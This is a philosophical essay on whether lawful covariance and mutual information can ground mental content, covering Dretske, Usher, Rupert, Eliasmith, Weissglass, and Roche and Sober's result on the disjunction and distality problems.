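# Covariance and Representation: Whether Lawful Correlation Can Ground Content, and What Sets Representational Explanation Apart

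## Covariance, causal explanation and content

Theories of mental content try to explain how a state inside an animal or a machine can be about something outside it. Causal theories start from the fact that many inner states vary with features of the world. For example, a certain group of nerve cells fires when a dog is near and mostly does not fire otherwise. On a causal theory, the firing is about dogs because dogs cause it in a way the theory must specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces modern work on the idea to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe. These theories usually aim to explain meaning using only physical things and the relations between them, without presupposing any meaning, but no version is generally accepted.

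A tree stump with twelve rings means that the tree lived for twelve years, and smoke over a forest means fire. Someone looking into the garden at dusk thinks that there is a dog out there. Of these three, only the thought can be false. If nothing is burning, haze over the trees does not mean fire, even if an onlooker concludes that it does. A tree may add no ring in a very bad season, so a twelve-year-old tree can have eleven rings. If a forester counts them and writes "eleven years", the mistake is in the forester's record, not in the stump. A fox can prompt the thought that there is a dog, and the thought is then false because its content is still that there is a dog.

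Smoke and tree rings have *natural meaning*, which Paul Grice described in 1957. Thoughts and sentences can both be false, but sentences, like road signs, get their meanings from convention. Causal theorists usually try to explain thought first, since people can presumably think about stopping before they agree on what a red octagon means.

The *content* of a state is what it is about, or what has to be so for it to be true, such as that there is a dog in the garden. Its *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern of activity that carries the content, such as the firing of certain nerve cells. *Misrepresentation* happens when a state occurs but its content is false.

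The *content question* is why the firing is about a dog and not about a fox, a four-legged animal or a patch of light on the retina. The *status question* is why the firing is a representation at all, when so many states of the body have causes and effects but are about nothing. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián call an answer to the content question "semantic" and an answer to the status question "metasemantic". They compare the pair to a problem about consciousness, where explaining why a person sees blue and not red would not explain why the person has any experience.

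### What "nomic" adds to correlation

Things can vary together by accident or because of a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the difference with two examples from the philosopher Carl Hempel: all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, and all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. Even if both are true, only the second supports claims about cases that never occurred. If someone had heated another flask of gas, it would have expanded, but joining the board would not have made anyone bald. Covariance that holds by law is called *nomic* covariance.

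Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, applied the point to instruments. A thermometer in one room shows 72°F, and the house next door happens to be at 72°F too. The thermometer carries information about its own room because it would not have shown 72°F unless that room had been at 72°F. It carries no information about the house next door, even though the temperatures match, because it could have shown 72°F whatever the temperature there.

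Philosophers have no agreed test for what counts as a law, and many generalisations that biologists rely on have exceptions, including Mendel's rule that each of two gene variants has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell. Requiring exceptionless laws before speaking of nomic covariance in a brain would therefore be rash. A weaker requirement is that the covariance would hold across some range of unobserved cases, but whether it does depends on which cases the range includes. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, imagines a forest where footprints are an excellent sign of quail. They would be a much poorer sign if the forest also held many pheasants with the same feet.

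### Forward and backward, pointwise and average

Suppose an animal meets 100 others at dusk, and researchers record whether a state R occurs in its brain at each meeting.

| | R occurs | R does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Fox | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The *forward probability*, P(R|S), is the probability of the internal state given the world feature. Here P(R|dog) = 18/20 = 0.9. The *backward probability*, P(S|R), is the probability of the world feature given the internal state. Here P(dog|R) = 18/30 = 0.6. The backward probability depends on how common dogs are. If only 5 animals in 100 were dogs, and R responded to dogs and foxes at the same rates as now, P(dog|R) would drop to 0.24 while P(R|dog) stayed at 0.9.

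A respectable figure in either direction does not yet show that R is a guide to anything. As Stegmann points out, B may accompany A 20 percent of the time and turn up just as often without A. The two coincide, but A does not raise the probability of B at all. What is needed is a comparison with the base rate, and *mutual information* supplies it. The pointwise form compares two particular events:

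i(s; r) = log₂ [P(s|r) / P(s)]

For a dog and R this is log₂ (0.6/0.2) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The forward probability gives the same answer, since 0.9/0.3 is also 3. For a fox and R the value is log₂ (0.4/0.8) = −1 bit, because a fox is half as likely once R has occurred as it was before. A value of zero would mean the two events are independent.

The average form takes the pointwise value for every combination and weights each by how often that combination occurs:

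I(S; R) = Σ P(s, r) log₂ [P(s, r) / (P(s) P(r))]

In the table it comes to about 0.30 bits. Someone who knows only the totals has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the animal is a dog or a fox, and learning whether R has occurred removes 0.30 of those bits on average.

For a theory of content, the average is the less useful quantity because, as Dretske remarked, one can average how much information messages carry but not what they carry. There is no average of the news of a grandmother's stroke and the news of a daughter's wedding. A theory of content also needs lawful probabilities, and the counts in a table are evidence of these but can mislead. Two telephones might ring together a hundred times by pure chance, and in Dretske's view neither would then carry information about the other.

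### Causes as things one could change

One way to explain R without mentioning content is to use the *interventionist* account of causation, whose best-known philosophical defender is James Woodward. On this account, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, applies the same idea to explanation. On his view, to explain an outcome is to trace what it depends on, meaning what would have made it different.

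Nomic covariance can hold between two things when neither causes the other. The stock example is a barometer, whose readings covary with storms by law because air pressure affects both. A falling needle is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* expresses this in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which "do" marks a value set from outside. P(storm | low reading) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

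An *intervention* on X that tests its effect on Y must take complete control of X. Neither the intervention nor any of its causes may affect Y by a path that bypasses X, and the intervention must not change Y's other causes. A drug trial can violate these conditions because giving patients a pill may help them through their expectations, a path that bypasses the drug, even if the drug does nothing.

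An intervention need not be something anyone can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides although no one can move the moon. As critics point out, the definition of an intervention already uses the notion of a cause, so the account cannot reduce causation to something simpler. But the test is still informative, because the causal facts used in the definition concern the intervention and its side effects, not the link between X and Y being tested.

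In the example of the animal at dusk, putting a dog where the fox was, in the same light and at the same distance, makes R more probable, so the presence of a dog helps to explain R. If the animal also bolts when an experimenter switches R on with an electrode, then R helps to explain the bolting. Both are good causal explanations, and neither requires saying that R is about anything.

### Dretske's definition, and why it excludes error

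Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* was the most influential attempt to get from lawful covariance to aboutness. By its definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Dretske also assumed "channel conditions", circumstances treated as fixed when calculating the probabilities, such as the spring inside a gauge being unbroken. Later writers tend to group both under background conditions. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if this is certain given the reading and the background conditions, but not given the background conditions alone.

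Dretske requires certainty partly for arithmetical reasons. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could make F 0.91 probable and G 0.91 probable while leaving "F and G" below 0.9. It would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may leave A below the threshold. C would then carry no information that A, even though C carries the information that B and B carries the information that A. Dretske also wanted information to be the sort of thing that yields knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

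In *Probability and information*, Suppes found none of this persuasive. Real particle counters give false alarms and miss particles, and it would be absurd to conclude that physicists get no information from them. People also expect a message to degrade as it passes along a chain. Suppes is surely right about how scientists use the word "information". Dretske could answer that a good instrument does reach certainty when the channel conditions are held fixed, but even if we grant that, a more serious problem remains.

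Suppose a state represents whatever it carries information about. Then R represents a dog only if P(dog|R) = 1, in which case R never occurs without a dog and cannot misrepresent. If foxes sometimes set R off, as they do in the table, P(dog|R) falls below 1 and R does not carry the information that a dog is present. It carries at most the information that there is a dog or a fox, which is true. In general, anything else that can set R off is added to its content, so R is never mistaken. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of a thermometer that may have a hole in the glass. A column at the 10°C mark guarantees only that the glass is sound and it is 10 degrees, or that there is a small hole and it is 10.5, or a larger hole and it is 11, and so on for everything that might interfere. This is a case of the *disjunction problem*, so called because the content becomes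 a string of alternatives joined by "or".

Perhaps dusk should not count among the proper channel conditions, so that only dogs set off R under those conditions. But one seems to need to know what a representation is about before one can choose its proper conditions, since, as Ryder observes, recognising a tuba takes good light and recognising a star takes darkness.

Dretske recognised that beliefs can be false even though information cannot, and proposed that a state gets its content during learning. A child whose teacher corrects mistakes develops an inner state that responds to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state misrepresents the aeroplane, because its role, acquired in training, is to carry information about birds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that an aeroplane flying over on the last day of lessons would have set off the same state, which leaves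 no clear reason to say that the child learned "bird" rather than "bird or aeroplane". Appealing to what the teacher meant would explain one meaning by another. The psychologist Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) responds to the problem differently, by comparing probabilities instead of requiring certainty.

The question about content for these theories is whether any measure of nomic covariance can determine what a state is about while still allowing the state to be wrong.

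Dretske gives an example that bears on the status question. A friend has arranged to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times more. The listener hears this and believes that the friend has come; the noise also scares off a fly. If the pattern changed but the loudness stayed the same, the fly would still leave, but the listener would no longer form the belief. For Dretske, the information causes the belief because the property that carries it, the pattern, is what causes the belief. He admitted that in such a simple case one could just mention the pattern and leave out information. He thought the word became useful when endlessly varied inputs lead to the same belief and have nothing in common except the information they carry. Even if he is right, Artiga and Sebastián object that anything in a causal chain carries information about its causes and effects, and most such things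 represent nothing. This leaves the question of what calling a state a representation explains that naming its causes and effects does not.

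## Usher's statistical theory, worked on an animal's alarm response

In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher proposed an account of primitive concepts, the inner states with which a person or animal sorts things into kinds. On this account, a state represents the feature of the world that sets it off most reliably. Usher does not require certainty, as Dretske did, so a state can represent dogs even though foxes sometimes set it off, as long as dogs set it off more reliably.

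### One measure, two comparisons

Artiga and Sebastián state the theory as a pair of conditions. A state R represents a feature S if and only if

1. P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every rival feature S′, and
2. P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every rival state R′.

Condition 1 uses forward probabilities and requires that dogs set off R more reliably than foxes, cats or anything else does. Condition 2 uses backward probabilities and requires that a dog be more probable given R than given any other state of the same animal. To illustrate the second condition, Artiga and Sebastián imagine a group of nerve cells, MAMMAL, that responds to mammals in general. Even if dogs trigger MAMMAL most reliably, it does not represent dogs, because a more specialised group, DOG, is a better sign of them.

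Both conditions come from pointwise mutual information, which is the same in either direction:

i(S; R) = log₂ [P(R|S) / P(R)] = log₂ [P(S|R) / P(S)]

To find what R represents, we hold R fixed and compare features. P(R) is then constant, so the feature with the most mutual information is the one with the highest P(R|S), which is condition 1. To find which state represents S, we hold S fixed and compare states. P(S) is then constant, so the state with the most mutual information is the one with the highest P(S|R), which is condition 2. The logarithm preserves order, so it doesn't affect either comparison.

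Usher's theory needs no arbitrary threshold such as 0.9, because only the order of the probabilities matters. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had objected to statistical theories that nobody could count all the unrealised situations the probabilities are supposed to cover. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, replied that it is enough to know which of two probabilities is larger. In practice, researchers use a neutral setting, assuming that settings favouring one answer balance those favouring the other. That assumption matters more than Usher allows, because the order can depend on the mixture of views and weather, which neither condition fixes. For example, foxes seen head-on in fog may set off R more often than dogs seen from behind.

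Condition 1 also deals with the disjunction problem. The probability of R given "dog or fox" is an average of its probabilities given a dog and given a fox, weighted by how common each animal is, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. In the 100 meetings at dusk, R followed 90 percent of dogs and 15 percent of foxes, and therefore 30 percent of the two combined, so "dog" ranks above "dog or fox".

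By the same arithmetic, "large dog in good light" will probably score higher than "dog". And if dogs are the best trigger of MAMMAL, then MAMMAL cannot represent mammals either, because mammals as a whole trigger it less reliably than dogs do. What a state represents therefore depends heavily on which features are candidates. In 2004 Usher compared a kind only with other kinds "known by the network". That may exclude large dogs in good light, if the animal has no separate state for them, but it does not solve the problem with MAMMAL.

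Usher requires causation as well as covariance. Suppose songbirds fall silent only when a predator is very close, and an animal becomes alarmed at the predator's smell. The silence might then predict the alarm better than the mere presence of a predator does. But the silence does not cause the alarm, so it is not a candidate for what the alarm represents. Being a cause is not sufficient either, because wind can cause an alarm on a particular night without being what the alarm is about.

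### A thousand rustles

A hard case for a statistical theory is a vulnerable animal whose alarm state, which represents danger, occurs far more often than danger does. Suppose the grass near the animal rustles 1,000 times, 10 times because of a predator and 990 times because of the wind. The alarm state follows a rustle caused by a predator with probability 0.9 and one caused by the wind with probability 0.1.

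| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wind | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 alarms, 99 (about 92 percent) are false. The animal may still be doing well, since a needless dash for cover does it little harm, while a predator it fails to notice may kill it.

Condition 1 holds for "predator" because the probability of an alarm is 0.9 given a predator and 0.1 given wind. Condition 2 also holds, because the probability of a predator is 9/108, or about 0.083, given an alarm and 1/892, or about 0.001, given no alarm. The alarm therefore represents a predator, and 99 of its 108 occurrences are misrepresentations. The alarm carries log₂(0.9/0.108), or about 3.06, bits of information about a predator and log₂(0.1/0.108), or about −0.11, bits about wind. An alarm lowers the probability of wind from 99 percent to 92 percent, but wind is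 still by far the most likely cause of any given alarm.

The result depends on conditioning in the right direction. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd’s Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes an earlier theory by the philosopher Dan Lloyd on which a state represents whatever has the highest probability given that state. By that rule the alarm represents wind. Bayes' theorem shows why:

P(predator|alarm) / P(wind|alarm) = [P(alarm|predator) / P(alarm|wind)] × [P(predator) / P(wind)] = 9 × 1/99 = 1/11

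The factor of 9 describes how the animal responds, and the factor of 1/99 describes its surroundings. Comparing features by forward probability leaves out the factor of 1/99.

To compare states, Usher uses backward probabilities, which here are the probabilities of a predator given each state. Suppose the animal is awake for all 1,000 rustles. Wakefulness then accompanies every predator, while the alarm misses one in ten, so forward probabilities would make wakefulness the better sign of predators. Backward probabilities give the sensible answer that the alarm is the better sign, since a predator has probability 0.083 when the animal is alarmed and 0.01 when it is awake.

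In the abstract of *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher states that a concept represents the class of objects "most likely to have caused it", as specified by mutual information. This is easy to misread, because without the reference to mutual information it would be Lloyd's rule, and the alarm would be about wind.

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, proves the general result for a bird that often mistakes harmless things for cats. Let x be the probability of the bird's "cat" state given a cat, and y its probability given anything else. The state has more mutual information with cats than with non-cats if and only if x > y, however rare cats are. With only two features and two states, Usher's condition 2 also reduces to x > y, so it adds no further requirement in the alarm example. It can add one when there are more states to compare, as with DOG and MAMMAL.

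The theory therefore allows for a great deal of error. If wind set off the alarm with probability 0.6, more than 98 percent of alarms would be false and the content would still be "predator". But if that probability rose to 0.91, the content would switch to "wind", even if the animal still ran for cover exactly as before. Artiga and Sebastián argue that some animals that mimic dangerous ones produce such cases.

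### Errors, neurons and retraining

Usher's 2004 paper rejects the view, common in theories that appeal to biological function, that misrepresentation is a malfunction. Brains are noisy, so an animal will sometimes classify things wrongly even when every part of it is working normally. The same process produces the 9 true alarms and the 99 false ones. Usher adds that more noise can even improve performance, especially when an animal has to respond fast.

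This seems right about where many errors come from, but it does not by itself explain what makes them errors. Noise explains why the alarm occurs without a predator, but it counts as a mistake only because "predator" ranked highest in the comparison. Someone who thinks correctness requires a norm will ask why the best correlate should set the standard. Usher answers that nobody has proved that statistical dispositions are not enough.

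Usher also argues that the theory matches how neuroscientists work, and cites 1991 research by William Bialek and colleagues that used mutual information to determine what neurons represent. Artiga and Sebastián point to an older practice that follows David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 work on the cat visual system. In this practice, which is close to condition 1, researchers show an animal many stimuli, find the one most likely to produce a strong response in a neuron, and say that the neuron represents it.

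Eliasmith thinks that the usual practice relies too much on what the experimenter knows. An experimenter shows a monkey a face turned by a known angle, records a cell firing, and reports that the cell represents that face at that angle. But the monkey's brain has access only to the firing. Eliasmith wants researchers to infer the most likely stimulus from the firing rate. The content is then a hypothesis that there is a face at a certain angle, and it can be wrong. So fitting current practice supports a theory of content only as far as that practice is sound.

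Usher uses an experiment on monkeys as a case in which a cell's past and present point to different contents. Freedman and colleagues (2001), in *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex*, trained monkeys to sort computer-generated images into "cats" and "dogs". Morphing the images let them vary the shapes gradually and set an exact boundary between the categories. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex reflected an image's category. When they retrained a monkey to sort the same images into new categories, the activity reflected the new categories.

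According to Usher, some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Freedman and colleagues' abstract mentions new categories but not legs, though for the argument it matters only that the new grouping cut across the old one. On Usher's theory, such a cell used to represent cats and now represents members of the new category, because it now covaries best with them. If content depended on what a cell had mostly responded to in the past, the cell would still represent cats. One could reply that only the latest training counts. Usher answers that this concedes the point, since the new category is the right answer because the cell now responds more strongly to it.

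The rejoinder is too quick, because a defender of the historical theory could say that retraining gave the cell a new content by rewarding the monkey for using the new categories, and that the stronger response is only a result of this. The experiment does count against the idea that the first thing a cell learns fixes its content permanently. Some cells kept their old responses through the retraining, but as Usher says, they don't help us decide between the theories, because their past and present responses match.

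### Changing the comparison

Eliasmith's theory, finished the year before Usher's was published, also uses mutual information. Its *statistical dependence hypothesis* ties the content of a neural state to the set of causes on which the state depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions. Eliasmith then adds a second ranking of causes, restricted to current conditions, to identify what the state is responding to now. Misrepresentation occurs when the two rankings put different causes first. For example, the blowfly neuron H1 depends most strongly, across all conditions, on horizontal motion in the visual field. If an experimenter flashes still lights in quick succession, H1 fires as though something were moving. It is responding to the flashes, but its content is still that something is moving at a certain speed.

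Usher gives no account of what causation is. Eliasmith does, because dependence alone does not show what causes what. On Eliasmith's account, energy must pass from the thing represented to the neural state. Content also depends on how the state is used. If later processing uses a state to predict that something will be vicious, that is a reason to think the state is about a dog and not the light reflected from it, since light cannot be vicious. Because this appeal to use goes beyond covariance, Eliasmith's theory is a less pure test than Usher's of what covariance alone can do.

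Eliasmith also holds that whether something is an error depends on the standard applied. Someone who cannot tell cats from dogs and calls every cat a dog is not mistaken by the standard of their own abilities, but is mistaken by the standard of their neighbours. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical structure. Usher holds that the planet's inhabitants mean the same by "water" as people on Earth do, provided they are equally good at identifying it. Eliasmith would say that someone on Earth who called a sample of the liquid "water" before chemistry existed was wrong only by the standard of possible later observers who could tell the two liquids apart.

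Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, uses forward probabilities only. Rupert's theory is about terms in the *language of thought*, the inner symbols in which, on some theories, thinking takes place. A term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Rupert measures efficiency by a *success rate*:

success rate of kind K for term t = (times Ks caused t) / (times Ks caused any term at all)

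If members of a kind have caused a term of any sort 100 times, and that term was t in 45 of those cases, their success rate for t is 0.45. Rupert estimates that horses might cause only 5 percent of a person's HORSE thoughts, with the rest coming from conversation or trains of thought. But when a horse makes the person think of anything, the result includes HORSE perhaps 99 percent of the time. No other kind has nearly as high a success rate for HORSE, so HORSE refers to horses.

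The denominator rules out some unwanted candidates. A person's heart helps cause every thought the person has, so its success rate for any particular term is tiny. The denominator also excludes anything that goes unnoticed, in the sense that it causes no term. If the one predator that failed to raise the alarm had caused no other term either, predators' success rate for the alarm would be 9/9, not 9/10.

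The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that neither direction of reliability deserves priority, because which one an organism needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An animal short of food can chase many things that are not prey without serious harm. An animal that might be eaten during a mistaken chase needs to be nearly certain before it starts. Rupert replies that a state can refer to a kind despite a low success rate, as long as its rates for other kinds are lower still. A female that recognises only one in ten passing males of her own species can still have a state that refers to them.

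Neither Rupert's theory nor Weissglass's (2020) *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* has a counterpart to Usher's condition 2. Without that condition, several states can share a content, which Usher's strict inequality rules out. But MAMMAL could then represent dogs if dogs are its best trigger.

Weissglass starts from *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected an event e is, equal to −log₂ P(e). A signal means the event whose surprisal it reduces most, and it has no content if it reduces none. The reduction is log₂ [P(e|signal) / P(e)], which is again pointwise mutual information, so with ordinary base rates the rule gives the same ranking as Usher's condition 1. Weissglass's example, a made-up code for farm animals, has the same structure as the alarm example. One signal accompanies a duck more often than a chicken but means "chicken", because it raises the probability of a chicken by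 a larger factor.

Weissglass changes the baseline from the ordinary probability of an event to the average of its probabilities given each signal, with every signal counting equally. This is because the use of a code can itself be informative. For example, anyone who sees semaphore flags should already expect ships more than mountains. If "no alarm" is treated as the other signal, the baseline probability of a predator rises from 0.01 to about 0.042, and the alarm reduces the surprisal of a predator by 0.98 bits instead of 3.06. The alarm's content is still "predator". The choice of baseline can change the order of the events only when there are three or more signals. Weissglass also applies the formula to *predictive coding*, the hypothesis that brains constantly predict their input and pass on only corrections. There the baseline for a correction is the probability that the brain's model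 had assigned to the event.

The rule excludes most disjunctions for the same reason as Usher's. One signal in the farmyard code reduces the surprisal of "horse" by 1.43 bits and that of "horse or cow" by only 0.91, so it means "horse". But Weissglass wants some signals to have disjunctive contents, and allows them when two events tie for the largest reduction. Exact ties would be rare in nature, so events also count as tied when their reductions differ by no more than the noise of the system.

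The theories also differ over which candidates they allow. Rupert admits only natural kinds, meaning any kinds that successful science finds useful, apart from sciences that deal in thoughts and meanings. "Large dog in good light" is presumably not among them. The restriction suits Rupert's aim of explaining thought about natural kinds, but it is hard to apply consistently. Female chimpanzees with the swelling that signals fertility matter a great deal to male chimpanzees, but they do not obviously form a natural kind. Rupert suggests counting overlaps between natural kinds as natural kinds too, at least where a science like biology has a use for them, but is uneasy about how many new kinds this could let in. The theory also covers only simple terms whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions, such as an infant's first term for an object. An adult's HORSE is probably not one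 of them, so the horse example is only an illustration.

Weissglass does not say which events belong on the list. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this difficulty the *partition problem*. A theory that compares the probabilities of events presupposes one of many ways of dividing the world into events. Weissglass accepts that the surprise-reduction theory has this problem but regards it as a separate one, because a theory of probability does not have to specify which outcomes to distinguish, and a theory of content should not have to either. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because choosing the events already settles part of the content question.

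## Bees and hoverflies, dogs and retinal images: what probabilities leave undecided

Honeybees sting, and many predators leave them alone. The dronefly, a harmless hoverfly, looks and flies so much like a honeybee that predators often leave it alone too. Artiga and Sebastián use this pair to argue that Usher's theory still rules out some errors that animals plausibly make.

Suppose that a state R in a predator's brain makes it avoid an insect. Bees and hoverflies each set off R with probability 0.6, and of the insects the predator meets, 40 percent are bees and 60 percent are hoverflies. P(bee|R) is then also 0.4, so a hoverfly usually causes R. On Usher's theory, R represents neither bees nor hoverflies, because condition 1 requires what R represents to set it off more reliably than any rival does, and the two insects are tied. R doesn't represent "bee or hoverfly" either, since the probability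 of R given one or the other is still 0.6. Yet it seems natural to say that R means "bee", or perhaps "dangerous insect", and that the predator is wrong more often than right.

The trouble arises because good mimicry makes hoverflies set off R as reliably as bees do, or even more reliably. Frequent error alone would not cause it. The alarm in the rustling grass was usually false too, but it still represented predators because they set it off much more reliably than wind did. Where most bee-like insects are harmless, a predator may benefit from risking an attack. This is bad for real bees, so natural selection could favour bees that look less like typical bees. If P(R|bee) fell to 0.55 while P(R|hoverfly) stayed at 0.6, R would represent hoverflies.

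Rupert seems willing to accept results like this. He suggests that if males of another species set off a female's mating response more reliably than her own males do, her state might refer to those other males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this makes the animal's behaviour mysterious. Hoverflies are harmless food, so a state that meant "hoverfly" would give an animal little reason to avoid eating them.

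Perhaps R means only "bee-looking thing", in which case the predator is hardly ever wrong. Artiga and Sebastián allow that this might be right for a simple predator. But people can think about bees as such, and someone could live in a place where most of the insects they take for bees are hoverflies. This human case is less convincing than the predator's, though, because a person can look closer and count the wings, while the predator may get only a glance. Over all conditions, then, bees probably do set off a person's thought of a bee more reliably than hoverflies do.

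### Whether killing bees could change the content

Artiga and Sebastián also object that theories like Usher's make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a state represents. This objection holds against Lloyd's rule, which ranks features by backward probability. If 60 percent of the insects were bees, R would represent bees by that rule, and killing enough of them would make it represent hoverflies.

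Condition 1 uses forward probabilities instead. If someone kills three quarters of the bees at random, each surviving bee and each hoverfly still sets off R with probability 0.6, so the comparison gives the same result.

Condition 2 does use backward probabilities, but it compares different states as signs of the same feature. By Bayes' theorem,

P(bee|R) / P(no bee|R) = [P(R|bee) / P(R|no bee)] × [P(bee) / P(no bee)]

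Killing bees at random lowers only the last factor, which is the same for every state in the comparison. A bee becomes less probable given any of the states, but the order of the states stays the same.

Killing other insects can change which of two states makes a bee more probable. Suppose R responds only to bees and hoverflies, and another state, Q, responds just as strongly but only to bees and wasps. A bee is more probable given Q than given R while hoverflies outnumber wasps, but if someone wipes out the hoverflies, a bee becomes more probable given R.

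What R represents can also depend on which bees die. Suppose half of the bees look typical and set off R with probability 0.8, while the other half look odd and set it off with probability 0.4. The probability for bees overall is 0.6, so if the probability for hoverflies is 0.5, R represents bees. If all the typical bees die, the probability for bees drops to 0.4 and R represents hoverflies, although nothing in the predator has changed. The charge is therefore wrong as stated, but a narrower version is right.

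### Two states with one content, and one state with two

Usher's condition 2 lets only one state represent any given feature, but Artiga and Sebastián think that brains often have more than one. According to the *intersensory redundancy hypothesis*, matching information from two senses draws attention and helps learning. An infant might follow a moving object behind a screen more easily if it can also hear the object, because a network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent the object's path. But suppose the probability that the object is on that path is 0.8 given the visual network's activity and 0.7 given the auditory network's. Then, by condition 2, only the visual network represents the path. Artiga and Sebastián object that Usher's theory makes the hypothesis false by definition, when experiments should decide whether it is true.

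Condition 1 causes a similar problem for states with more than one content. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, and some physically different mixtures of light affect all three in the same way. Suppose two surface colours look the same for this reason. A state that responds to both plausibly represents either one, but if one colour triggers it slightly more reliably, Usher's theory implies that the state represents only that colour.

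Rupert's remedy is to let a term refer to two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above all others. One could loosen condition 2 in the same way, so that two states can share a content if they are equally good signs of it. Artiga and Sebastián answer that equal probabilities also occur when an animal regularly confuses two things. Under the loosened condition, the predator's state would mean "bee or hoverfly" and would never be wrong about a hoverfly. The matching colours and the matching insects can have exactly the same forward probabilities. But the colour case seems to involve a state with two contents, and the insect case a state with one content and many errors, so something other than those probabilities has to distinguish them.

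### Faces and the brain's own activity

The distality problem is to explain why a state is about an external object and not a nearer link in the causal chain. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate it with the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Suppose that faces activate a network there more reliably than any other object does, and that a face is the most probable object when the network is active. A neuroscientist would probably conclude that the network represents faces. But faces affect the network only through earlier brain activity, for example in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. The network will normally depend more closely on that activity than on faces, so theories like Usher's imply that it represents activity in the thalamus. Even if we exclude brain states as candidates for what the network represents, "face-looking thing" will tend to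 rank above "face".

Rupert could say that these nearer causes are not natural kinds. But his broad definition of natural kinds probably covers kinds of light and of nerve activity. Excluding these causes would also go too far, because some states of the brain plausibly do represent other states of the brain or body. Eliasmith instead proposes that a state cannot represent something if a computation inside the system accounts for the dependence between the two. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computation as the processing of representations, so applying this restriction would require already knowing which states are representations. The restriction also doesn't exclude light or things that look like faces, because they are outside the system.

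Artiga and Sebastián prefer to appeal to functions. A network's function might be to represent faces even if its activity depends more closely on the thalamus than on faces. They add that it would then be unclear what the statistics contributed.

### Why no ranking solves both problems

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober say that Artiga and Sebastián assert, but do not prove, that nearer causes have the closer statistical connection. Roche and Sober supply a proof that covers many more theories. They study *purely probabilistic* causal theories, which determine a state's content using only a list of its possible causes and the probabilities relating them to the state.

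The theories start from four ideas about what a state represents. It might represent a feature that is certain given the state, a feature whose probability the state raises, the feature that is most probable given the state, or the feature whose probability the state raises the most. Each idea also has a version that starts from the probability of the state given the feature, which makes eight theories. Two of them are equivalent, because if A raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of A. Joining two or more of the remaining seven with "and" produces 120 hybrids, and joining them with "or" produces another 120.

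Roche and Sober set lenient tests. A theory passes each one if it gives the right content for at least one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic. To solve the disjunction problem, it must give the content "dog", and not "fox" or "dog or fox", for a set on which both animals sometimes accompany the state. To solve the distality problem, it must give the content "dog", and not the retinal image or some cause further back than the dog, for a set in which the causes form a chain. Some of the theories solve one problem and some solve the other, but none of the eight, and none of the 240 hybrids, solves both.

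The 100 meetings at dusk from the first table show why. Suppose that a certain doggish image falls on the animal's retina in 96 percent of its meetings with dogs and 16 percent of its meetings with foxes. R follows this image with probability 0.9375, whether a dog or a fox produced it, and never occurs without it. The forward probabilities are unchanged, since 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9 for dogs and 0.16 × 0.9375 = 0.15 for foxes.

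| Candidate | Forward: probability of R given the candidate | Backward: probability of the candidate given R |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Fox | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Dog or fox | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Doggish image | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ranking by backward probability can never favour "dog" over "dog or fox". Nothing is both a dog and a fox, so

P(dog or fox|R) = P(dog|R) + P(fox|R)

If foxes ever accompany R, the sum is larger than P(dog|R), whatever the other numbers are.

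Ranking by forward probability puts "dog" above "dog or fox", but it also puts the image above "dog". The image *screens off* the dog from R, which means that once we know whether the image is present, learning that there is a dog does not change the probability of R. It follows that

P(R|dog) = P(image|dog) × P(R|image) + P(no image|dog) × P(R|no image)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(R|image) and P(R|no image). If the image makes R more probable, and dogs do not always produce the image, this average must be lower than P(R|image). In the example, the average is 0.96 × 0.9375 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.9, which is lower than 0.9375. Usher's condition 2 cannot change this result, because "dog" has already failed condition 1.

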